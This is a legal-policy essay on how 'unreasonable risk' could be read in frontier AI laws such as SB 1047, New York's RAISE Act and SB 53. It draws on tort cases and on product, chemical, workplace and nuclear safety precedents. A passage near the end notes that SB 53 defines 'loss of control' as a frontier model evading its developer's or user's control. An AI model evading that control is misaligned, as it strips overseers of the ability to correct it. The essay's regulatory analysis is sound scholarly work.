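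In July 2024 Anthropic proposed that the bill focus on holding companies responsible for catastrophes they had caused, instead of enforcing its requirements before any harm, according to the Los Angeles Times (2024). Courts find it easier to judge conduct when there is an accident to investigate. But penalties after the fact do very little about the largest harms, since a company whose model had killed a million people could never pay for it. The August amendments partly adopted Anthropic's approach by limiting penalties, but kept the power to seek a court order. Amodei then listed clarifying the standard of care among the bill's benefits, according to Campus Technology's *Anthropic Announces Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation* (2024). Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024) reported that Google, Meta and OpenAI stayed opposed.

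Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but he objected to the bill's choice of models by cost and computing power. He argued that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous, so the law could give people a false sense of security. He also objected that large models would face strict standards even when they performed the most basic functions, and that the bill ignored whether a system was used in high-risk settings or for critical decisions. He wanted rules based on evidence about what AI systems can do.

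The complaint about settings seems weak for this kind of danger, because a model that can guide someone through making a pathogen is as dangerous in an ordinary chat window as in a hospital. The complaint about computing power is stronger, because the number of operations is only a rough guide to what a model can do, though the bill told a state agency to update the threshold from 2027. In a statement from his office, Senator Wiener replied that the veto left companies building an extremely powerful technology with "no binding restrictions" from American policymakers.

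Newsom did not mention "reasonable care" or "unreasonable risk" in his veto message. A year later he signed SB 53, which also selects models by computing power, the feature he had criticised, but has no ban on unreasonable risk. The veto is therefore poor evidence that the test was unworkable.

### New York's ban and its removal

The RAISE Act's ban was simpler than California's. Its drafters copied the phrase "unreasonable risk" and set a casualty figure for "critical harm", but named no factors for deciding which risks of such harm were unreasonable.

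Governor Hochul signed the Act only after legislators had agreed to amend it, according to the law firm Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The amendments of March 27, 2026, removed the ban, the yearly independent audit and the Act's own protections for employees. They also cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

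Hochul's complaint that the Act lacked specificity was fair, since the Act had no test for "unreasonable". Whether a court would have found the ban too vague to enforce is a separate constitutional question. But the legislature could have fixed the problem by listing factors for deciding whether a risk was unreasonable. The same amendments that removed the word also created an office in the Department of Financial Services with power to make rules under the Act, and that office could have defined "unreasonable" before any penalty applied.

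The case for keeping the ban is clearest when a company estimates a 1-in-10,000 chance that its model will cause a million deaths. Under the first text, the company would have had to ask whether it could justify the release. Under the amended text, it may go ahead once it has assessed and summarised the risk. Defenders of the amendment can reply that such estimates are not yet good enough for a court to punish a company over them, and that publishing them is the way to improve them. That is a fair reason to delay penalties, but a weak reason to let a company release a model that its own staff consider unjustifiably dangerous.

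### What negligence law would put into the term

A judge who had to apply "unreasonable risk of critical harm" would probably have started from negligence law. Federal safety statutes use similar words but list their own considerations. The usual summary of American negligence law is the Restatement (Third) of Torts, a guide for courts written by the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and professors. It is not law, but courts often adopt it. It defines negligence as failing to take reasonable care under all the circumstances, and names three primary factors: the foreseeable likelihood that the conduct would cause harm, the foreseeable severity of that harm, and the burden of reducing or removing the risk.

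The American judge Learned Hand had put the same three factors into algebra in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). A barge broke loose in New York harbour, hit a tanker and sank with its cargo of flour. The barge's attendant had been ashore for 21 hours, and the court had to decide whether his absence was the owner's fault. Hand wrote *P* for the probability that the barge would break away, *L* for the injury if it did, and *B* for the burden of adequate precautions. The owner was at fault if *B* was less than *P* × *L*. With short winter days and barges constantly moving around the wartime harbour, Hand thought it fair to expect someone on board during working hours.

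Most precautions only reduce a risk, so the relevant *P* is the amount by which the precaution would lower the probability of harm. A guard rail that costs $1,000 and lowers the chance of a $100,000 injury from 5 percent to 3 percent saves $2,000 on average, so omitting it is negligent.

Fifteen years earlier, Hand had decided a case about industry custom, *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). Two tugs were towing coal barges up the Atlantic coast in March 1928 when a storm sank two of the barges. Radio forecasts would have sent the tugs into shelter, but neither had a working receiver, and most tug owners did not supply one. Hand found the owners liable anyway, because a whole industry may be slow to adopt a useful device and the courts, not the industry, decide what care requires. Kierans and colleagues note that a receiver cost little compared with the value of the cargo. Under the Restatement, following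 custom is evidence of care and departing from it is evidence of carelessness, but neither is conclusive.

The same reasoning applies to AI developers. If every large company tested its models for two weeks before release, one that did the same could still be negligent if a third week would have revealed a serious danger at little expense. SB 1047 would have kept this rule by making the comparison with rival developers' protocols relevant but not conclusive. Custom can also count against a company. Kierans and colleagues argue that voluntary standards, such as the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's risk management framework, already have potential legal weight because a court can use them as evidence of reasonable practice.

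But the tug owners could have bought a radio in any large port, whereas some of the precautions that would make a frontier model safe do not exist yet. *The T.J. Hooper* is a good precedent against a company that skipped a known test, but it gives little help when experts have no reliable test to recommend and the only remaining precaution is to wait.

### A worked calculation

Suppose a company could delay a release for several months while it strengthened its safeguards. The delay would cost $200 million and cut the chance that the model causes a disaster from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 20,000. The reduction is also 1 in 20,000 (0.0001 − 0.00005 = 0.00005).

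To compare deaths with dollars, federal agencies use the value of a statistical life. If each of 100,000 people would pay $137 to avoid a 1-in-100,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $13.7 million to prevent one expected death. The Department of Transportation's figure for 2024 is $13.7 million. Other agencies use similar amounts, though no single figure binds them all.

| Deaths in the disaster | Loss (*L*) | Expected loss avoided by the delay | Cost of the delay (*B*) | Result under the formula |
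|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $13.7 billion | $685,000 | $200 million | Releasing now is reasonable |
| 1 million | $13.7 trillion | $685 million | $200 million | Releasing now is negligent |

The two rows use the same probabilities and the same precaution and differ only in the number of deaths. The result changes at about 292,000 deaths. Valuing a life at $10 million or $20 million would move that threshold but change neither row's result.

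The first result shows only that one delay was not worth its cost, though even that may seem shocking, because 1,000 deaths is ten times New York's threshold for critical harm. It does not show that the release was reasonable, because the company would have to repeat the comparison for every precaution it could have taken. If an extra filter would halve the same risk for $500,000, leaving it out would be negligent even in the first case.

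This also limits how well the formula fits a ban on release. In negligence cases, the injured person usually points to a particular precaution that the defendant failed to take. Under SB 1047 and New York's first text, a court would have had to judge the release as a whole, including the danger that remained after every worthwhile precaution. A passage in the Restatement's second edition fits that task better. It treats a risk as unreasonable when it outweighs what the law regards as the usefulness of the act, or of the particular way of doing it. A court could then consider what good the model would do, as well as what would be lost by delaying its release.

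The result for a million deaths depends entirely on estimates that nobody can check. If the true chance of disaster were a tenth of the company's estimate, the delay would avoid an expected loss of $68.5 million, and releasing now would be reasonable. Barges break loose often enough for an owner to learn the odds, but an AI-assisted epidemic has never happened. The company making the estimate is also usually the one that will pay for the delay. Hand himself wrote in *Moisan v. Loftus* (1949) that, of the factors, only the burden of care was ever open to quantitative estimate, and often not even that.

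The formula also ignores who bears the risk. The $200 million cost of delay falls on the company's owners, who would profit from an early release, while the deaths would fall largely on strangers who had no say and might never use the model. Some judges have refused to weigh the two against each other. In *Bolton v. Stone* (1951), a cricket ball hit a woman on the road outside the ground, where balls had landed only a handful of times in some thirty years. The House of Lords found for the club because the risk was so small. But Lord Reid thought the difficulty of precautions should not count. If people could not play cricket there without creating a substantial risk, he said, they should not play there at all. On his approach, the company could not defend a substantial risk of an epidemic by pointing to the cost of delay, though a court would still have to decide whether 1 in 10,000 was substantial.

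The calculation also leaves out the benefits that other people would lose from a delay, unless the court adds them to *B*. Suppose that the model would speed up vaccine research and that 36 people would die because of the delay. Valued at $13.7 million each, their lives bring the cost of the delay to about $693 million, slightly more than the $685 million it saves. The release would then be reasonable even with a million lives at stake. Most people would hesitate to accept that so modest a benefit could excuse such a danger. The calculation gives this result because it treats a small chance of an enormous disaster as equal to a certain loss of a few dozen lives, which a court need not do. It can weigh the Restatement's factors without multiplying them.

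### What ordinary people judge reasonable

Judges rarely give the Hand formula to juries. California's standard instruction tells jurors to consider what a reasonably careful person would have done in the same situation. Both *Carroll Towing* and *The T.J. Hooper* were admiralty cases, which American judges decide without a jury, so neither shows how jurors would apply the formula.

In *How People Judge What Is Reasonable* (2018), the legal scholar Kevin Tobia tested how people understand the word "reasonable". He asked participants to estimate the average, ideal or reasonable amount of quantities that matter in law, such as the interest rate on a loan, attorneys' fees and the number of days for accepting a contract offer. The reasonable amount generally fell between the average and the ideal. For the delay before a criminal trial, for example, the mean estimates were 17 weeks for the average,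 7 for the ideal and 10 for what was reasonable. Tobia concluded that the ordinary concept of reasonableness is partly about what people do and partly about what they ought to do.

If jurors judged AI companies in this way, they would expect more than the industry's usual testing but less than perfection. Custom would influence them more than Hand allowed, because a lax industry would lower the average and therefore the amount of testing they considered reasonable. But Tobia asked about quantities such as weeks and fees, not dangers of mass death. Jurors might well give much less weight to common practice when the harm is an epidemic.

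The evidence on costs and benefits is worse for the formula. In Jaeger's experiments, cost-effectiveness made no difference. In *Corporate Risk Analysis: A Reckless Act?* (2000), the economist W. Kip Viscusi gave almost 500 jury-eligible adults scenarios about a company that had declined to make a product safer. Participants did not reward the company for weighing the cost of the improvement against the lives it would save. They tended to award higher punitive damages when the company had used a higher value for a life, apparently because they took the larger number as a starting point.

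Something similar seems to have happened in a real trial. In 1999 a Los Angeles jury ordered General Motors to pay $4.9 billion to six people burned when their car's fuel tank caught fire. The jurors had seen a 1973 memo in which an engineer estimated that deaths in such fires cost the company $2.40 per car. The judge later cut the punitive part from $4.8 billion to about $1.1 billion. Lawyers remember the verdict, but it proves little by itself, since the injuries were terrible and there was other evidence.

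A company that wrote down the calculation above would be doing what Hand's formula seems to require, but it would also be creating the document most likely to anger a jury. SB 1047 would have made this problem worse, because it would have required developers to record their tests and assessments in detail. A legislature that wants companies to reason this way should say in the statute that a good-faith comparison of costs and risks is not itself evidence of fault.

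### Negligence or strict liability

Negligence law still applies to developers in both states. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the Yale law professor Ramakrishnan defends negligence as the main basis of liability for these companies. Negligence covers harm however it occurs, including through theft of a model's weights, an open release or a dangerous use inside the company. Product liability would miss many of these cases because the company has not sold anything.

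His other main argument concerns benefits to people who pay the company nothing. A model that finds flaws in software can help a hospital fix them and help a criminal exploit them. If the company had to pay for every such crime, even when it had been careful, but earned nothing from most of the protection, it might withhold a tool that did more good than harm. Under negligence, a court can consider those benefits when it decides whether the release was reasonable.

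Ramakrishnan admits that negligence law has gaps and proposes that courts fill them. If a company carelessly releases a sales agent that defrauds a customer, the customer usually cannot recover under existing negligence law, which seldom protects people against purely financial loss. He would extend the developer's duty to cover acts by a model that would be crimes or intentional torts if a person committed them. He would also let a jury infer carelessness from a model's plain malfunction alone, for example if it encouraged a child to commit suicide. The child's family would then not need an expert to reconstruct what the company did wrong in training.

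The alternative is strict liability, under which a company pays for the harm it causes even if it took reasonable care. American law already applies this rule to abnormally dangerous activities such as blasting. The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), a model bill from an advocacy group, would extend it to frontier developers whose models cause at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, $1 billion in property damage or significant disruption of critical infrastructure. Harms could be added together over any 12 months, so ten $300 million incidents in one year would count, though they would not under SB 53. Victims could sue, and a company could not defend itself by arguing that the model had acted on its own.

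The institute's central argument is that victims cannot show a company was careless when the evidence about design, training and safety choices is inside the company, and that under strict liability they would not have to. The court would have to decide whether the model caused the harm and whether the harm was large enough, but not whether a one-in-100,000 risk was reasonable, what would have been lost by a delay or how much the vaccine research was worth. It would still have to judge whether disruption was "significant" and whether harm from later versions of a model was "reasonably foreseeable", since a developer that publishes its weights would be liable for such harm.

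Ramakrishnan's malfunction rule would answer part of the argument about proof, but only where the model has obviously malfunctioned. If a terrorist instead obtained accurate answers to a series of innocent-looking questions, the rule would help less, and strict liability would give victims an advantage. The drawback, as Ramakrishnan notes, is that a company might hold back a useful model because it would pay for the misuse but could not charge for most of the benefit. The size of that drawback depends on how much outsiders benefit, which nobody has measured.

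Either rule deters less when the harm is larger than the company can pay for. In the earlier example of a disaster with a million deaths, the $200 million delay lowers the company's chance of losing everything by 1 in 20,000 under strict liability. A company that cares only about money would therefore delay only if it were worth more than $4 trillion. Under negligence, a company that took reasonable care owes nothing, so delaying can remove the full 1-in-10,000 chance of ruin, and the company would delay if it were worth more than $2 trillion. (This assumes that a court would not excuse a company that failed to delay on the ground that half the danger would have remained anyway.) Negligence thus gives more companies a reason to delay, but under either rule a company worth less than $2 trillion would save money by releasing at once.

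Ramakrishnan raises a further problem that exists under any liability rule. The threat of lawsuits discourages companies from investigating risks that nobody yet understands and from disclosing what they find, although the public depends on them to discover the dangers. He concludes that liability after harm occurs is inadequate and in some respects perverse, and that government bodies or neutral experts need the power to check beforehand how developers investigate and reduce risk.

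## Borrowing a meaning from product, chemical and workplace safety law

Judges have also interpreted "unreasonable risk" outside negligence law, because Congress put the phrase into statutes on cars, consumer goods and chemicals from 1966 onwards. Congress used similar phrases for workplaces and nuclear reactors. If an AI statute bans "unreasonable risk" without defining it, as New York's first text did, lawyers on both sides will search these older cases. Justice Felix Frankfurter wrote in 1947 that a transplanted word "brings the old soil with it", and courts often presume that a legislature that copies an established legal phrase also adopts its meaning.

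The presumption helps only if the phrase has one established meaning, but "unreasonable risk" has several. Whether a danger is unreasonable depends partly on the cost of removing it under some of these statutes, while cost is irrelevant under others. The company with the vaccine model could therefore win or lose depending on which cases the judge consulted.

### Pool slides and lawn mowers

The U.S. Congress passed the *Consumer Product Safety Act* in 1972 to protect consumers against "unreasonable risk of injury" from products. The Senate's bill had defined the phrase as a balancing test, according to the Consumer Federation of America's *The Consumer Product Safety Commission*, but Congress left the definition out of the final law. The commission the act created can issue a safety standard only if the standard is "reasonably necessary" to eliminate or reduce an unreasonable risk.

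The commission's first standard was for swimming pool slides. Adults who slid headfirst could hit the bottom of the pool and be paralysed, so the commission required warning signs. It also recommended placing large slides over deeper water. Because children might drown there, it required a chain on the ladder to discourage them. More than 350,000 slides were in use, and the commission had found no more than 11 cases of paralysis in six years. The industry estimated the risk to users at about one in 10 million, lower than an average person's risk of being killed by lightning. Aqua Slide 'N' Dive, which had made 95 percent of the slides, challenged the standard.

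The Fifth Circuit (1978), a US federal appeals court, adopted a test from an earlier case about bicycles. An agency may issue a regulation if the severity of the injury, "factored by the likelihood", offsets the harm that the regulation does to manufacturers and consumers, including higher prices, fewer choices and products that work less well. Senators had given the example of a sharp knife, whose risk is reasonable because a dull knife would be useless, though the risk of the same blade in a child's cutlery set might not be. The judges added that people who know about a danger and accept it may be choosing reasonably.

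The judges set aside the signs, the ladder chain and the installation instructions, but they did not hold that a risk of one in 10 million was too small to matter. They thought paralysis was so terrible that virtually any standard that actually promised to reduce it would seem justified. But the commission had not shown that its measures would work. It had never tested its signs, and a consultant had tried the chain only on his neighbours' children. The commission's study of lost sales also came out after the deadline for public comments, so nobody could challenge it in time.

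In *Southland Mower Company v. Consumer Product Safety Commission* (1980), the Fifth Circuit applied the same test to lawn mowers, whose blades injured an estimated 77,000 people a year. The manufacturers accepted that mowers needed guards at the back, but objected to a rule that mowers also keep feet out of the chute where the cut grass comes out. In a study of 36 foot injuries, only one had happened there. The judges struck out the rule because one injury was too little evidence, and said that an unreasonable risk must be a "real, and not a speculative" one.

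They also explained how severity and likelihood trade off. Even a very remote chance of an extremely severe injury can be unreasonable if a standard would reduce it effectively without making the product much more expensive, scarcer or less useful. If the injury is less severe, the agency has to prove that it is more likely. Losing a toe was serious, but not so serious that almost any chance of it would make the risk unreasonable.

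### General Motors and the cost of a warning letter

The National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966 required carmakers to warn owners about any defect related to safety, and Congress defined safety by reference to "unreasonable risk of accidents". In the 1970s General Motors refused several government orders to send such warnings, and the federal appeals court in Washington had to decide what the phrase meant.

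The D.C. Circuit's *United States of America v. General Motors Corporation* (1975) concerned an order over truck wheels that collapsed, often under heavy loads. The court found from the Senate hearings that Congress had chosen "unreasonable" to signal a "commonsense" balance of safety against cost. Manufacturers don't have to build brakes that never need new linings. But because drivers do overload trucks, wheels have to withstand ordinary misuse, though not gross and unforeseeable abuse.

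The next dispute was about 1959 and 1960 Cadillacs, whose steering could fail when a part called the pitman arm broke. General Motors' expert predicted that the roughly 40,000 cars still on the road would cause only two more injuries, with less than a 1 percent chance of a death. In *United States v. General Motors Corporation* (1977), the D.C. Circuit majority nevertheless held that the risk was unreasonable on the undisputed facts. General Motors had sold six times as many replacement pitman arms for these cars as for neighbouring model years, the arms had broken while people were driving, and drivers lost control of the car when one broke.

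Later that year the D.C. Circuit went further in *United States of America v. General Motors Corporation* (1977), a case about badly fitted carburetor plugs that had let petrol spill and caused at least 665 engine fires. General Motors predicted between less than one and three future injuries. The court replied that even an "exceedingly small" number of injuries was unreasonably large in this case. It thought this was still consistent with balancing safety against cost, because the government was asking the company only to notify owners, not to build a perfect car at any expense.

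These rulings established that cost matters in vehicle law, but that a small danger is enough to be unreasonable when the remedy is a letter. In *United States v. General Motors Corp* (1987), a different car case, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia summarised the earlier rulings as creating a presumption that any defect involving a loss of control is an unreasonable risk.

### Chemicals before and after 2016

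The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 let the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) regulate a chemical that "presents or will present an unreasonable risk of injury to health or the environment". The EPA had to protect people adequately "using the least burdensome requirements". In 1989 it banned nearly all uses of asbestos, which causes cancer.

In *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991), the Fifth Circuit overturned EPA's asbestos ban. It held that EPA should have started with the mildest option, such as a warning label, and worked out the costs and benefits of each step before reaching a ban. EPA had only compared a world with no new rules to a world with no asbestos. The court held that this comparison could not justify a ban, because banning almost any product would make the world safer.

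The judges also objected to the cost per life saved. Banning asbestos pipe would have saved about three lives at a cost of $128 million to $227 million, or roughly $43 million to $76 million each. Even without adjusting for inflation, that is at least three times the $13.7 million the Department of Transportation uses as the value of a life. EPA answered that the ban would save more people after 2000, when its calculations ended. The judges replied that uncounted benefits may decide a close case but cannot justify costs of any size, especially when the agency chose to stop counting after 13 years.

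According to Rothschild (2024), the Toxic Substances Control Act was long considered a dead letter after EPA failed to ban asbestos. Congress rewrote the act in 2016, and EPA must now decide whether a chemical presents an unreasonable risk "without consideration of costs or other nonrisk factors". If it does, EPA must regulate the chemical until the risk is no longer unreasonable, and it considers cost only when choosing among possible rules. Congress also removed the requirement that EPA choose the "least burdensome" rule. In 2024 EPA banned chrysotile, the last type of asbestos still in use in the United States, and a challenge to that rule was pending before the Fifth Circuit in mid-2026.

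EPA's recent decisions show the two steps. In January 2026, it announced that 1,3-butadiene, which manufacturers use to make synthetic rubber, presents an unreasonable risk to workers in 11 of the 30 uses it studied. Mondaq's *EPA Publishes Final Risk Evaluation For 1,3-Butadiene* (2026) reported that EPA will consider economic effects and the chemical's benefits when it writes the rule. In May, EPA found that 1,2-dichloroethane, which is used to make PVC plastic, presents an unreasonable risk to workers in 15 uses but none to consumers or the general population, according to the National Law Review's *EPA Releases Final Risk Evaluation for 1,2-Dichloroethane* (2026).

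Even with cost left out, EPA has to make a value judgement, weighing how bad an illness is, how many people face it, whether some of them are especially vulnerable, and how uncertain the estimates are. For workers' cancer risks, it has often used a benchmark of 1 in 10,000 over a working life, but not as a strict cutoff.

The latest appellate ruling on EPA's finding of unreasonable risk is *East Fork Enterprises v. EPA*, which Bergeson's *The East Fork Decision* (2026) dates to September 15, 2026. EPA had found that methylene chloride, a solvent, presented an unreasonable risk as a whole chemical. According to Legal 500's *EPA Sends Revised TSCA Risk Evaluation Procedures Rule To OMB For Review* (2026), the Fifth Circuit held that EPA must make a separate finding for each condition of use, meaning each way in which people make, use or dispose of the chemical, and may not assume that workers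 go without protective equipment when the evidence shows otherwise. EPA had proposed similar changes in 2025. It sent its final rule to the White House budget office on November 4, 2026, and the rule was still under review later that month.

Two other court decisions from 2026 did not rule on this finding, though it is easy to think they did. The National Law Review's *TSCA Mid-Year Update* (2026) reports that the Ninth Circuit sent back a rule on decaBDE, a flame retardant, because EPA lacked good evidence for leaving some routes of exposure unregulated. EPA had made that rule under a separate provision for chemicals that persist in the environment, which does not require a finding of unreasonable risk. The same court also sent back a case about fluoride in drinking water, in which a district judge had made the finding himself in 2024 on a citizens' petition. The act therefore sometimes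 leaves the question to a judge with no agency finding to review.

### The Benzene case

The Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 defines a workplace standard as one "reasonably necessary or appropriate to provide safe or healthful employment", and does not use the phrase "unreasonable risk". For toxic substances, the Labor Department must set the limit that best ensures, "to the extent feasible", that no employee suffers material impairment of health. In 1978 the department's safety agency, OSHA, cut the limit for benzene in workplace air from 10 parts per million to 1, because benzene causes leukaemia and OSHA knew of no safe level of exposure. The oil industry argued that OSHA had not shown that 10 parts per million was dangerous.

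In *Industrial Union Department v. American Petroleum Institute* (1980), the Supreme Court ruled for the industry by five votes to four. Justice John Paul Stevens, writing for four justices, reasoned that "safe" does not mean free of risk, since people drive cars and breathe city air. Before it regulates, OSHA must therefore find that workers face a significant risk and that a new standard would reduce it. Stevens wrote that a one-in-a-billion chance of dying of cancer from a drink of chlorinated water is clearly not significant, but that a reasonable person might well think the risk significant if regularly breathing petrol vapour that is 2 percent benzene had a one-in-a-thousand chance of being fatal.

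These figures differ by a factor of a million, and Stevens did not draw a line between them. He wrote that the requirement was not a "mathematical straitjacket" and that OSHA could use cautious assumptions about cancer. The fifth vote came from Justice William Rehnquist, who thought that Congress had given OSHA too much power without guidance, so no majority agreed on the significant-risk test. Lower courts and OSHA have followed the test anyway. A year later, in a case about cotton dust, the Court held that OSHA need not weigh costs against benefits once it has found a significant risk, because "feasible" means capable of being done.

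OSHA then reassessed the benzene data. It estimated that exposure to 10 parts per million over a working life would cause about 95 extra leukaemia deaths per 1,000 workers, and in 1987 it issued the same limit of 1 part per million. The Court's requirement had delayed the limit by nine years without changing it, but OSHA now had an estimate of how many deaths it expected to prevent.

These laws would treat the same risk differently. Suppose 1,000 workers use a solvent that gives each of them a 1-in-500 chance of fatal cancer over a career, and a substitute would cost their employers $200 million. On average, two workers would die, so the substitute would cost $100 million per life saved. Under the reasoning in *Corrosion Proof Fittings*, that cost would probably defeat a ban. Under the amended chemicals act, EPA could find the risk unreasonable without considering the cost. Under the Benzene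 test, the risk is twice the level that Stevens thought might well be significant, and OSHA would then ask whether the industry could manage the change.

### Adequate protection from nuclear accidents

In nuclear law, Congress left the regulator to decide most of what the safety standard means. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 requires a reactor's operation to provide "adequate protection to the health and safety of the public" but does not define "adequate". The Nuclear Regulatory Commission developed the meaning through licensing decisions and technical rules. In 1987 the federal appeals court in Washington held that the commission may not consider cost when it decides what adequate protection requires, but may do so when it requires safety beyond that level. Two years later the same court rejected a demand by the Union of Concerned Scientists that the commission define the phrase in advance.

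In 1986, 32 years after the act, the commission published numerical safety goals. A reactor should add no more than 0.1 percent to nearby residents' existing risk of dying in other accidents, and no more than 0.1 percent to their risk of dying of cancer. The accident goal works out at about 1 in 2 million a year for each person. The commission also used a supporting target that each reactor should suffer severe core damage less than once in 10,000 years. These goals resemble a risk acceptance criterion, a stated line between permitted and prohibited risk. But the commission adopted them as aims for its rules as a whole, and a plant could miss one and still provide adequate protection.

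### Comparing the laws

| Law | Statutory words | Does cost help decide whether the words apply? | What follows | Typical data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer products | "unreasonable risk of injury" | Yes | Safety standard or ban | Counts of injuries |
| Vehicles | "unreasonable risk of accidents" | Yes, but little when only a warning is at stake | Warning to owners, and free repair since 1974 | Reported failures, tests of parts |
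| Chemicals before 2016 | "unreasonable risk of injury" | Yes, for each possible rule | Anything from a label to a ban | Exposure levels, cancer studies |
| Chemicals since 2016 | "unreasonable risk of injury", costs excluded | No | A duty to regulate, with cost considered in choosing the rule | Exposure levels, cancer studies |
| Workplaces | "reasonably necessary or appropriate" | No | Exposure limit, as far as feasible | Studies of workers and animals |
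| Nuclear power | "adequate protection" | No | Licence conditions | Failure records for parts, accident models |

Kaminski's *Regulating the Risks of AI* describes risk regulation as a "legal transplant" with several possible origins, and warns that each version brings its own tools and problems. A judge who borrows a meaning from an older statute should therefore compare the two statutes' purposes, the consequences of applying the term under each, who decides, and what data that person has. A precedent is a good guide only on points where the differences between the statutes do not undermine the court's reasons.

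### Purpose and consequence in AI statutes

Consumer product law protects buyers, who can read a warning and decide to use a pool slide anyway. The judges in the pool slide case remarked that such an informed choice may be reasonable. That remark should not apply to an AI statute about mass casualties, because the people who might die in an AI-assisted epidemic are mostly strangers to the company and its users. A court could still balance severity and likelihood as the judges did, because that balance does not depend on who chose the risk.

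The legal consequence of finding an unreasonable risk matters even more. The consumer product cases are the better guide for a ban on release, like the one in New York's first text, because it resembles a product ban. A court following those cases would consider what the public loses when a useful product disappears, so the vaccine research would count in the company's favour. Under the post-2016 chemical test, the court would have to ignore the research. That test makes sense in chemicals law because EPA weighs benefits later, when it chooses a rule. New York's ban had no later step, so a court that left benefits out of "unreasonable" would never have considered them.

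Most of SB 53 only requires companies to assess and disclose risks, and for those duties the comparison leads to the opposite conclusion. The statute uses "material" rather than "unreasonable", but a court could still learn from how judges have treated duties to warn. A company should not be able to call a risk immaterial because preventing it would be expensive, just as EPA may not call a chemical's risk reasonable for that reason. The carburetor case also supports a low threshold for disclosure, since adding a paragraph to a transparency report costs a large developer very little.

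In that case, though, nobody disputed that some of the remaining cars would catch fire. The judges therefore held that a small number of expected injuries was enough, not that a small chance of any injury was. The pool slide case is closer to the company's one-in-100,000 estimate, because the judges there took a one-in-10-million risk seriously given its severity.

*Corrosion Proof Fittings* applies least to AI statutes. The court required the regulator to consider every milder option first because the chemicals act then contained the words "least burdensome". Congress has since removed those words, and none of the state AI laws contain them. The court's warning against relying on unquantified benefits is sensible in any field, and it applies as much to a company that justifies a risky release with vague promises of future cures as to an agency that bans one.

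### Decider and data

In nearly all of these cases, an agency judged the risk first, after studying the danger and usually after inviting public comment. The judges who found one foot injury to be too little evidence were deciding whether a government commission could impose a rule on a whole industry. Their holding does not mean that a developer may wait for more injuries before acting on a danger. The holdings on how far judges should defer to an agency also help little under a state law in which the company judges first.

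Frontier AI differs most from the older subjects in the data available. The mower rule rested on tens of thousands of injuries a year, and even the rare slide accidents had happened 11 times. Scientists can estimate how the number of cancers rises with the dose of a chemical. Estimates of catastrophic risk from AI rest mostly on tests of what a model can do and on scenarios about what someone might do with it. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) found that the field lacks a stable scientific consensus, and noted that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems.

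In 1983 a court overturned the consumer commission's ban on home insulation that gave off formaldehyde. The commission had relied partly on a study in which rats developed nasal cancer after breathing far more of the gas than people breathe at home. According to the Environmental Law Reporter's (1983) summary of the ruling, the commission had not worked out the risk at the levels the insulation actually produced. A test in which a model answers difficult virology questions has the same weakness. It may show a dangerous ability without showing how often a real attacker would find the model, get past its safeguards, obtain the materials and succeed.

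If courts applied that ruling strictly to AI, no regulator could act on a catastrophic risk before the first catastrophe. But courts in the consumer cases require less evidence of likelihood when the injury is extremely severe. In the steering case, Judge Harold Leventhal, who dissented in part, thought that if the defect had come to light when the cars were new, the government could have enforced a warning "without waiting to see how many people would be hurt or killed". He also put the burden of collecting data on General Motors, which could have asked its dealers and customers what happened when steering arms broke. An AI developer is in a similar position, since it can test its own model and examine how people use it. The dissent is not binding, but its reasoning suits AI better than the formaldehyde ruling when the consequence is a warning or a report. A court could fairly require more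 evidence for a ban.

Judges can also keep the requirement that a risk be "real, and not a speculative" one if they apply it to the steps that lead to the harm. A regulator might show by experiment that a model helps novices complete a dangerous laboratory procedure, and by other evidence that some groups want to do so. The regulator could not give a precise probability of an epidemic, but it would have evidence for some of the steps that could lead to one.

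The numbers from workplace and nuclear law do not work for catastrophic risk, even where the arithmetic is easy, because they measure the danger to one exposed person, such as a reactor's neighbour. A danger shared by everyone on Earth looks small by that measure. Suppose again that a model creates a one-in-100,000 yearly chance of an epidemic that kills a million people. Spread over 8 billion people, that adds about 1 in 800 million to each person's yearly risk of death, which is 1/400 of the nuclear accident goal and close to the risk that Stevens dismissed in a glass of water. Even if the yearly chance of the epidemic were 1 in 1,000, an average of 1,000 deaths a year, each person's added risk would still be a quarter of the nuclear goal.

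The method nuclear regulators use is more useful. Engineers estimate the likelihood of accidents that have rarely happened by tracing chains of failures, and they have records of how often individual pumps and valves break. AI researchers can trace similar chains, but they have no such records of how often people who try to defeat each safeguard succeed. Nuclear regulators also spent decades judging particular plants before they published numerical goals, which is another reason to leave a numerical likelihood out of an AI statute for now.

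*East Fork* is less useful for deciding how to divide up a finding, because "conditions of use" is a term from the chemicals act and nobody can list every use of a general-purpose model. Its holding on protective equipment is more relevant to whether a company should estimate a model's risk with its filters switched on. By analogy, an assessor should count safeguards where there is evidence that they work in practice. The analogy is imperfect because attackers try to defeat a filter, whereas a worker usually wants her respirator to work, so the evidence should include attempts to break the filter.

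The same phrase can mean different things in different areas of law. In the car cases, "loss of control" means that a driver cannot steer, and a crash is the obvious result. In SB 53, it means that a frontier model evades the control of its developer or user, which might lead to a disaster or only to a cancelled experiment. The shared phrase would not justify applying the presumption from the car cases to SB 53.

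A legislature can spare judges much of this work by stating which precedent it has in mind, or at least whether costs and benefits count. Congress used eight words to settle whether costs count for chemicals, 25 years after *Corrosion Proof Fittings*.

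## Assigning the judgement to developers, auditors, agencies or courts

Congress could settle the place of cost in chemicals law with eight words because the EPA was there to make the remaining judgements. Legislators who leave "material" or "unreasonable" open in an AI statute also have to decide who will apply the term. Someone has to decide how much risk a company may run, and someone has to check that the company stays within that limit. A restaurant that sets its own limit on how long to keep fish, and inspects its own fridge, can serve bad fish without breaking any rule. An outside inspector helps only a little if the restaurant still sets the limit.

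### Developers drawing their own lines

In the three states that require safety frameworks, large developers decide what risk is acceptable by setting their own thresholds for dangerous capabilities. California's requirement is in *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*. A threshold is usually a level of ability, such as being able to guide a novice through making a known pathogen. When a model reaches the threshold, the company adds safeguards of its own choosing.

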